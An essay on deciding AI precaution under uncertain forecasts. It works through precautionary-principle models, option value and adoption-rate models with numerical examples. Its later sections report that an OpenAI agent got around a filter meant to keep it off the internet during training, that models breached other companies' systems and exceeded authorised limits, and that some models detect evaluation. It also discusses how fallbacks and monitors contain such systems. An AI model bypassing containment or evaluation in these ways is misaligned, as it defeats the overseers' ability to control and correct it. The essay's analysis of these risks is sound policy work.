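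The same findings weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that, if anyone must use these estimates, the superforecasters' deserve more weight because forecasting specialists usually outperform subject experts. In this tournament the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the experts did better on AI. The RAND review cites an earlier analysis of 95 predictions about the arrival of advanced AI, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that human-level general AI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

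A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised the strongest objection to their conclusion by asking how, if forecasts of extinction are unreliable, they can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. They answered that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of justifying their estimates, and they set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. Their burden-of-proof rule is a defensible political principle for deciding who must provide evidence before a government acts, but it doesn't make a low estimate more accurate than a high one.

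Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts much of the criticism but wants to replace the single number rather than abandon the estimate. He uses a six-sided die to distinguish randomness from ignorance. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. She can be sure of only one star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have a star, since only two are known to be blank, and he calls this upper limit of 4/6 Plausibility. If she had to give a single probability, she might say 1/3, the share of the sides she has seen that have a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 measures her ignorance.

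Lohn applies this to a group of people worried about AI who put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%. That figure could come from strong evidence, with a weight of 0.25 for extinction and 0.75 against, or from almost no evidence, with a weight of 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 assigned to ignorance. Extinction would have a Plausibility of 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second. The margin model has the same defect, because someone with good evidence of a close race and someone with no idea when either date will come can both arrive at a 50% chance of late safeguards. Lohn recommends asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. Officials would still need a rule for acting on the answers.

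People can also disagree about how to average their uncertainty. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, argues that averages mislead when the inputs to a risk estimate are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. He puts the best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. The ordinary average is about 10%, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1.4%. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that the case for the geometric mean was much weaker than the essay implied, and a reply conceded that there was a reasonable argument for the simple mean too. The ordinary average is correct if the forecaster wants the probability of catastrophe given her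 own beliefs. The geometric mean has better support as a way of combining several people's forecasts.

Governments may not need to agree on the level of risk if they can agree on how much a measure would change it. The RAND review makes the related point that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether her decision would alter that chance. The margin model can estimate such a change, and the table shows how much an extra year of preparation, which increases m by one, would reduce the chance that safeguards arrive late.

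| Expected margin before the extra year | Reduction, s = 2 | Reduction, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years early | 4.4 points | 6.8 points |
| A tie | 19.1 points | 9.9 points |
| 3 years late | 9.2 points | 8.2 points |

When the margin is fairly predictable, the value of the extra year depends heavily on who is right about m. When it is less predictable, the year reduces the risk by about 7 to 10 percentage points in all three cases, although estimates of the risk itself still range from 23% to 77%. Clara and David could therefore roughly agree on how much the year would reduce the risk while disagreeing widely about how large the risk is. To weigh the year against its drawbacks, they would still need to know how often late safeguards lead to catastrophe, which they could estimate only with the kind of judgment that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

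## Choosing a precautionary rule

Step 6 of the argument from missed forecasts is that society should take precautions before anyone can prove the danger. Few people object to paying for protection against a small, known chance of disaster, as households do when they buy insurance. It is harder to decide what to do about dangers that nobody has thought of, because a planner can't assign them a probability.

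### Inferring unknown dangers from past surprises

Being unaware of a possibility is different from thinking it unlikely. The forecasters who predicted 12.7% on MATH knew that a score of 50% was possible but gave it a very low probability. The forum writer who had never imagined that companies would connect early general-purpose AI to the internet had not assigned that outcome any probability.

The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, ask what a person can reasonably believe about her own unawareness. They treat her as a player in a game who sees only some of the possible moves, and prove that she cannot deduce that any are missing, because she can check only the possibilities she already knows about. But if she has repeatedly discovered possibilities she had left out, and has never been able to show that her list was complete, she has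 inductive support for believing that it is incomplete now. Likewise, if everyone around her has overlooked something, she probably has too. This reasoning doesn't tell her what is missing or how likely it is.

Experience can also give her confidence. Grant and Quiggin think that if she has always foreseen everything that mattered in simple, familiar problems, she can treat her list as complete for the next one. She should therefore sort her decisions by how often each type has surprised her.

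Most of the missed forecasts of AI progress don't support this induction, because the forecasters had considered the outcome and misjudged its probability. The EU's AI Act is better evidence, because its first draft made little provision for general-purpose models. Other people had foreseen what surprised the forum writer, so a planner can make her list longer by asking more people.

### The secure rule and two forms of the principle

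The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective measures before a threat of serious harm is proven. In a companion paper, *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2012), Grant and Quiggin build two versions of it from the argument about unawareness.

Grant and Quiggin start from a secure rule, a course of action that unforeseen events cannot make worse. An example of the kind they use is refusing to approve a new chemical plant, because the planner understands what happens if nobody builds it. She may still face known risks that she can assign probabilities to. They set the value of the secure rule at zero and compare everything else with it. A strategy is open to unfavourable surprises if experience supports the claim that some unconsidered event would make it turn out worse than the secure rule.

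- **The Strong Form:** where a secure rule exists, exclude any strategy that is open to unfavourable surprises.
- **The Modified Form:** exclude such a strategy unless the planner can change it to include a fallback option.

A fallback option is something a decision-maker can do after a bad surprise to keep her loss below a known amount. That loss must be smaller than what she expects to gain if there is no surprise.

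Under both forms, the planner discards the excluded strategies, then chooses among the rest by expected value. She can't calculate whether discarding them will improve the outcome, because the calculation would have to include possibilities she is unaware of. Someone who knew every possibility could calculate this, and Grant and Quiggin judge each rule from that person's point of view.

### A project with an unlisted hazard

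Grant and Quiggin analyze a project algebraically, and invented numbers make their analysis easier to follow. The project brings a benefit of 10 and has a 20% chance of doing damage, which the planner believes would cost 20. She is unaware of a severe kind of hazard that would make the damage 150. There is a 30% chance that the hazard is severe, and a study costing 1 would reveal which kind it is.

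If damage occurs, it averages 0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 20 = 59, so approving the project without a study is worth 10 − 0.2 × 59 = −1.8. The planner thinks approval is worth 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6, and the study looks like a waste to her because she can't imagine a result that would change her decision.

If she does the study first and finds the ordinary hazard, she approves the project and gets 10 − 4 − 1 = 5. If she finds the severe one, approval would be worth 10 − 0.2 × 150 = −20 before the cost of the study, so she refuses and loses only the 1 she spent. The average is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 1 = 3.2.

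| Strategy | Value as the planner sees it | Value if the severe kind has a 30% chance | Value if it has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve without a study | 6 | −1.8 | 3.4 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Study first, then decide | 5 | 3.2 | 4.4 |

Refusing is better than approving blindly if the chance of the severe kind is 30%, but it is the worst of the three options if the chance is 10%. In the second case, the Strong Form is too cautious. It rules out even the study, because the planner might pay for it and then have to abandon the project. The Modified Form allows the study because her loss can't exceed 1.

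In this example, studying first is best whenever the severe kind has a chance between 5% and 83%. Below 5% the study isn't worth doing, and above 83% it would reveal the severe hazard so often that she does better to refuse at once. Grant and Quiggin show more generally that the Modified Form beats the Strong Form if blind approval does worse than the secure rule, a fallback exists, and a bad surprise is less likely than not. In their conclusion, they appeal to common sense to support the last condition, since something that happens more often than not is hardly a surprise.

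The example also assumes that the study never misses the severe hazard. Suppose the study detects it only half the time, and the planner approves the project whenever the study finds nothing. Studying first is then worth 0.2 instead of 3.2, and if the study detects the hazard less than about 47% of the time, refusing the project is better. For AI, the Modified Form therefore depends on the quality of the tests, and some models can already detect when they are being evaluated.

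### Who must produce the evidence

Companies usually propose AI projects, and governments decide whether to allow them. The company receives the benefit and pays for the study, while the public suffers most of the damage. If the regulator approves everything that has no known hazard, the company has no reason to look for one. With the numbers above, the company earns 10 and the public bears an expected loss of 11.8.

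If the regulator instead refuses any project without a study, the company does the study, because it can expect to gain 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 1 = 6. Society can expect to gain 3.2. Since the company doesn't pay for the damage, it would do the study whenever the chance of the severe hazard was below 90%, whereas a planner who bore all the costs would do it only below 83%. Grant and Quiggin therefore interpret the precautionary principle, in the contested public decisions where it is usually applied, as putting the burden of proof on the project's proponent.

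A well-known version of the precautionary principle comes from a 1998 meeting of scientists, officials and activists at Wingspread in the United States. They declared that precautions should not wait until science has established cause and effect, and that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof. The milder Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government could follow the Rio version by requiring companies to report incidents, but under the Wingspread version it would have to block a model until the developer had shown that the model was safe.

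A company that runs its own study has a reason not to find the hazard, a problem Anthropic acknowledged with its old thresholds. The rule works better if someone outside the company designs or checks the tests.

### Whether strong precaution forbids every option

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) rejects strong versions of the principle because they lead "in no direction at all". Regulating and not regulating both create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids both. A government that blocks a medical AI system may prevent fatal errors but may also cause deaths that the system would have prevented.

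Sunstein explains why the principle nevertheless seems to give clear guidance. People feel losses more strongly than gains they never receive, and they focus on hazards that come easily to mind. Many people worry about air travel, for example, but few pay much attention to heat waves. People also look at a single danger and overlook the wider effects of regulating it. Someone worried about AI may therefore vividly picture a rogue system but give little thought to a disease that better AI would have helped researchers cure sooner. Sunstein accepts the principle's aims, including protection against remote risks, but wants regulators to consider all the risks at once.

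Grant and Quiggin largely accept the logic of Sunstein's objection. They say the principle is incoherent unless a secure rule exists, because otherwise every strategy might be open to unfavourable surprises and the planner would have nothing to choose. Where refusal is secure, the paralysis Sunstein describes doesn't arise, because the principle allows refusal.

The dispute then turns to whether refusing to develop more capable AI is secure. People have centuries of experience of living without a given chemical plant, but a world without more capable AI can also produce disasters that nobody has listed, such as a pandemic that better tools might have stopped. Calling the status quo secure is therefore also an inductive judgment.

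Surprises can also be good. Grant and Quiggin describe a funder choosing between a development project with predictable results and research projects with unpredictable discoveries. If the best research project looks worth 2 less than the development project, the funder would reject it on an ordinary comparison. But if research has usually produced unforeseen benefits worth more than 2, she should set aside a budget for it. She has the same kind of inductive evidence of unlisted possibilities as the cautious regulator, but hers supports the opposite policy. The argument from surprise therefore needs the further premise that surprises in the field have mostly been harmful.

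### Waiting in order to learn

Option value is a different reason for caution, and it doesn't depend on unknown dangers. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked whether to develop a wilderness when its future value was uncertain and nobody could undo the development. They showed that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for postponing. The OECD defines the resulting "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying a decision to take an irreversible action. Quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

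Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish the weights of an AI model, the internal numbers that allow anyone to run it. Publishing would bring a benefit of 4 in the first year and 6 afterwards. There is a 20% chance that criminals would use the model to cause damage of 40 after the first year, so the expected damage is 8. Publishing now is worth 4 + 6 − 8 = 2. If researchers will know within a year whether the model is dangerous, the company can wait and publish only if it is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. Waiting gives up the first year's benefit but avoids the expected damage.

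Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whatever the developer did. If people can learn about the danger only by using the model, the company learns nothing by waiting. After a year it would expect to lose 2 by publishing, so it would never publish, and waiting is worth 0. If it could withdraw the model as soon as researchers found the danger, publishing now would be worth 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 8.8.

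| | Researchers learn with time | Researchers learn only from use |
|---|---|---|
| The company can't withdraw the model | Publish now: 2; wait: 4.8 | Publish now: 2; wait: 0 |
| The company can withdraw the model | Publish now: 8.8; wait: 4.8 | Publish now: 8.8; wait: 0 |

Only one of the four cases favours waiting. Published weights can't be withdrawn, because people keep their copies. A company that sells access through its own servers is closer to the bottom row.

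Some harms also build up gradually, like those from carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked whether a society should cut back sooner on a product that causes such harm if it expects science to reveal how harmful the product is. Expecting better information is a reason to wait, because people will later know how much they need to cut. But the possible damage keeps building up while they wait, which is a reason to cut back now.

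Gollier and colleagues show that the second reason outweighs the first only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Risk aversion is a dislike of gambles, and prudence is the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier. In a common family of utility functions, which describe how much people value wealth, a single number γ determines both. At wealth x, absolute risk aversion is γ/x and prudence is (γ + 1)/x, so the condition becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. Economists often assume that γ is above 1, in which case the prospect of learning is a reason to cut back less today. Gollier and colleagues call their condition restrictive but plausible, and find that it hardly changes if the accumulation is irreversible.

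To settle the evidence dilemma, a regulator therefore has to know whether the harm accumulates, whether she can reverse it, and whether the evidence will arrive if she does nothing. Expecting scientists to know more about AI soon isn't enough to settle it.

### Two models of AI adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) models an economy that can switch to a new technology one sector at a time. The technology may lead to a disaster, for example through disinformation or cyberattacks. If it does, some of the sectors that have already switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one will ever come. For example, if that chance starts at 20%, and disasters arrive at a rate of 10% a year when one is coming, the estimate falls to about 8% after ten years without one and 3% after twenty.

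Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster gradually, starting in the sectors where it is least dangerous, and speed up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. A technology that improves faster should often be adopted more slowly, because the damage it could do grows with its abilities and a short delay matters less when most of the benefit lies in the future.

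Their formula gives the size of this effect. Suppose the new technology is 50% more productive than the old one, which improves by 2% a year. Suppose also that people discount the future at 5% a year, the disaster has the probabilities above, and half the sectors can't switch back. If the new technology improves by 3% a year, a sector should adopt it now only if the damage in a disaster would be less than 1.22 times what the technology produces there. If it improves by 4%, the limit falls to 1.11. The productivity gap also widens faster at 4%, which favours adoption and can outweigh this effect in the early years.

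Without regulation, companies may adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use at different rates in different sectors or, if that isn't feasible, temporarily banning it in the sectors where it could do the most harm.

They also assume, mostly to keep the model simple, that society learns at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that assumption. In its two-period model, the chance of detecting a harm in the first period equals the share of possible uses that society has adopted, so society learns nothing if it adopts none.

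Suppose AI yields a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, also causes damage of 4 in each period. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. The table shows the best choice in the first period.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Society can reverse adoption | Society can't reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Adopt fully | Adopt about 69% |
| 30% | Adopt fully | Don't adopt |

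At a 30% chance of harm, full adoption has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period. But society then knows for certain whether AI is harmful and continues only if it isn't, which adds an expected benefit of 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63 in the second period. If society can't reverse adoption, it still learns whether AI is harmful but has to live with any damage. In that case, society does best to hold back some uses at 20%, in case AI turns out to be harmful, and to adopt none at 30%.

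Gans has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which may appear while society can still respond. His reasoning doesn't extend to a catastrophe that nobody survives, or to a model that behaves well until it is widespread. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption has a weakness too, because laboratory tests may never reveal how millions of people will use a system. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends a middle course of small experiments that expose harms while they can still be limited. The Modified Form allows such experiments because they are studies with a fallback.

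Both models also require the planner to know roughly how bad the damage would be. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on how to analyse the risks of advanced AI, notes that Acemoglu and Lensman's framework doesn't cover learning about the size of the damage, and considers what happens if a regulator greatly overestimates it. In the example above, if the true damage is 2 and she thinks it is 4, she may hold back a technology that society should adopt. Grant and Quiggin's filter doesn't need the estimate, but its user can't calculate how much she gives up by being cautious.

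### Whether anyone can choose a secure option for AI

An AI company that declines to build a dangerous model can't prevent its competitors from building one. *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* (Gollier and Treich, 2003) discusses why companies in a competitive economy are unlikely to take precautions on their own. Competition also undermines the Strong Form, because a company's refusal to build a model doesn't protect the public from unlisted hazards if a competitor builds it.

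Suppose the planner considering the project with the unlisted hazard has a rival. If she refuses, there is a 60% chance that the rival carries out the same project without a study, with the same effects on the public. Refusing is then worth 0.6 × (−1.8), or about −1.1, instead of 0. Studying first is worth −0.4, because the rival may still go ahead after the planner finds the severe hazard and refuses. If she shares the result and the rival also stops, studying first is worth 3.2 again.

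None of the planner's options is secure if she acts alone, although studying first is still the best of them. The most valuable addition is an agreement that makes the rival respond to the same evidence. A single government can have something close to a secure option if it can block every developer who might build the system. The United States could block American companies, but not Chinese ones that follow a few months behind.

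In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed coordination of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, agreement within the industry on the speed of progress and, eventually, cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators without waiting for other companies. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk also supported Amodei. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, though his company had held back one of its models.

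President Trump opposed a slowdown, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowing never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). That week he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Without a law like the one Amodei proposed in November, each company's refusal is at best a partial precaution.

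A voluntary pause may still help if it persuades other companies to stop or gives safety researchers time. But it may make matters worse if a careful company stops and only careless ones continue. This concern was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause.

### Pauses and limited releases as fallbacks

AI companies used something like the Modified Form several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how, for two weeks in August, the company paused some of its reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns by receiving rewards for success. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it limited access to GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities, which kept open the option of withdrawing them if its testers found something alarming.

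Later that month, an OpenAI agent got around the filter meant to keep it off the internet during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic also delayed a model, which by December it planned to release in January.

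These cases show that a developer can stop, and that even a company in a close race can tolerate a stop of a few weeks. They are weaker evidence that the fallback limits the damage, because the summer pauses came only after models had breached other companies' systems. A more capable system might do far more damage before anyone noticed, or might interfere with the attempt to stop it.

In the September incident, OpenAI's filter was a barrier meant to keep the agent contained, and it failed. The fallback was to halt the run, which worked because the staff found out in time and the agent had done little. This suggests that a planner who wants to rely on the Modified Form should ask how long a system could act before someone detected the problem, and how much damage it could do in that time. She can test both by staging a failure and measuring how quickly the staff respond.

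### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that because nobody can list AI's harms in advance, governments should strengthen society's ability to absorb harm of any kind instead of restricting AI to prevent speculative harms. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades because people and organisations adapt slowly. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace, which would leave time to find and correct problems.

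One example of resilience in this sense is defending against phishing when the message arrives. Email filters and browser warnings work whether a person or any AI model wrote the message. Restricting the most capable models protects people only until someone else builds a similar model. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would create single points of failure and weaken the competition and outside scrutiny that help people discover problems. They want governments to fund research on risks and monitor how AI fails in use, so that later decisions are based on better evidence.

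This is a serious answer to step 6 because it assumes that AI progress is unpredictable. It also fits the margin model, in which safeguards that respond quickly to surprises greatly reduce the chance of being late. For example, a defence against all phishing messages doesn't require forecasting when AI will become good at writing them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against restrictions, though, depends on a forecast that AI's effects will spread slowly enough for society to adapt. If missed forecasts weaken confidence in predictions of rapid change, they also weaken confidence in this one. AI does far less in real research work than its benchmark scores suggested, which supports their forecast, but AI's cyber capabilities and AI companies' revenue have grown faster than most people expected. Resilience also takes time to build, and a hospital can't replace its old computers in the weeks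 between the release of a new model and the first attack that uses it.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues against demanding strong evidence before governments act. It notes that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries called for more evidence to delay regulation, and argues that a high standard of proof leads officials to neglect risks that are hard to study. Companies hold much of the evidence about AI, so a government that waits for proof may depend on documents that companies don't have to publish. The paper proposes that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, and sets out 15 goals for such rules.

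Sunstein's article also cites case studies of governments that responded too slowly to real dangers, including asbestos. These examples show that waiting for proof can do harm, but they include only dangers that turned out to be real. A fair test would also count false alarms and what people gave up because of them. Gans gives one indication of such losses. Patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after the courts seemed likely to extend manufacturers' liability for them, according to work by Galasso and Luo.

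Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Casper and his co-authors that governments should learn more about how AI fails, but they disagree about whether to restrict AI while the evidence is poor. A law that requires companies to report incidents would satisfy both sides, but they would disagree about one that caps the speed of AI research.

### Four facts that decide between the rules

The rules give different advice mainly because they assume different facts, and four of these matter most.

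| Fact | If it is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| People can reverse the step | Try it and learn from use | Wait, if waiting will bring information |
| Delay is expensive | Use a quick study or a limited trial | Refuse or postpone until the tests improve |
| A fallback limits the damage | Use the Modified Form | Use the Strong Form, if a secure option exists |
| Surprises have mostly been harmful | Add caution beyond the calculated risk | Rely on the calculation, or leave room for good surprises |

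The appropriate precautionary rule differs between decisions about the same model. A company that sells access through its own servers can cut off customers within hours, so a limited release with close monitoring makes sense. If it publishes the weights, it can't take them back, so the value of keeping its options open favours waiting unless equally capable weights are already available. For training, the choice depends on whether staff would notice the model escaping in time.

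Letting AI systems improve their successors with little human supervision is the hardest case for a precautionary rule. Developers have no experience reversing it, and nobody has tested a fallback against a system more capable than the people who would have to stop it. The Strong Form would rule it out if all the leading developers could refuse together. Since they can't yet, each company has to weigh the danger of going ahead against the danger of leaving the decision to its rivals. An agreement to share test results and to stop in response to the same evidence would help more than another estimate of when AI will be able to do this.

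The harm from delay is also easy to exaggerate or ignore. A two-week pause in training does the public almost no harm, while a ten-year ban could lead to many deaths if AI would otherwise have sped up medicine. Someone who thinks AI progress has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe can support the pause and oppose the ban without contradiction, because the pause provides a chance to learn while doing much less harm.

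The last fact is the least certain. The forecasting record shows whether results came sooner or later than people expected, but it provides little evidence of whether they did harm. A model that solves a mathematical problem years early may be a welcome surprise, while one that attacks another company's computers during a test is clearly a bad surprise. A regulator could start collecting evidence of harm now by recording each incident that nobody had listed beforehand, whom it harmed, and how long it took to stop. If such incidents are mostly minor and quickly contained, the record would support limited trials. If they become more serious or take longer to stop, it would support the Strong Form wherever governments can make refusal effective.
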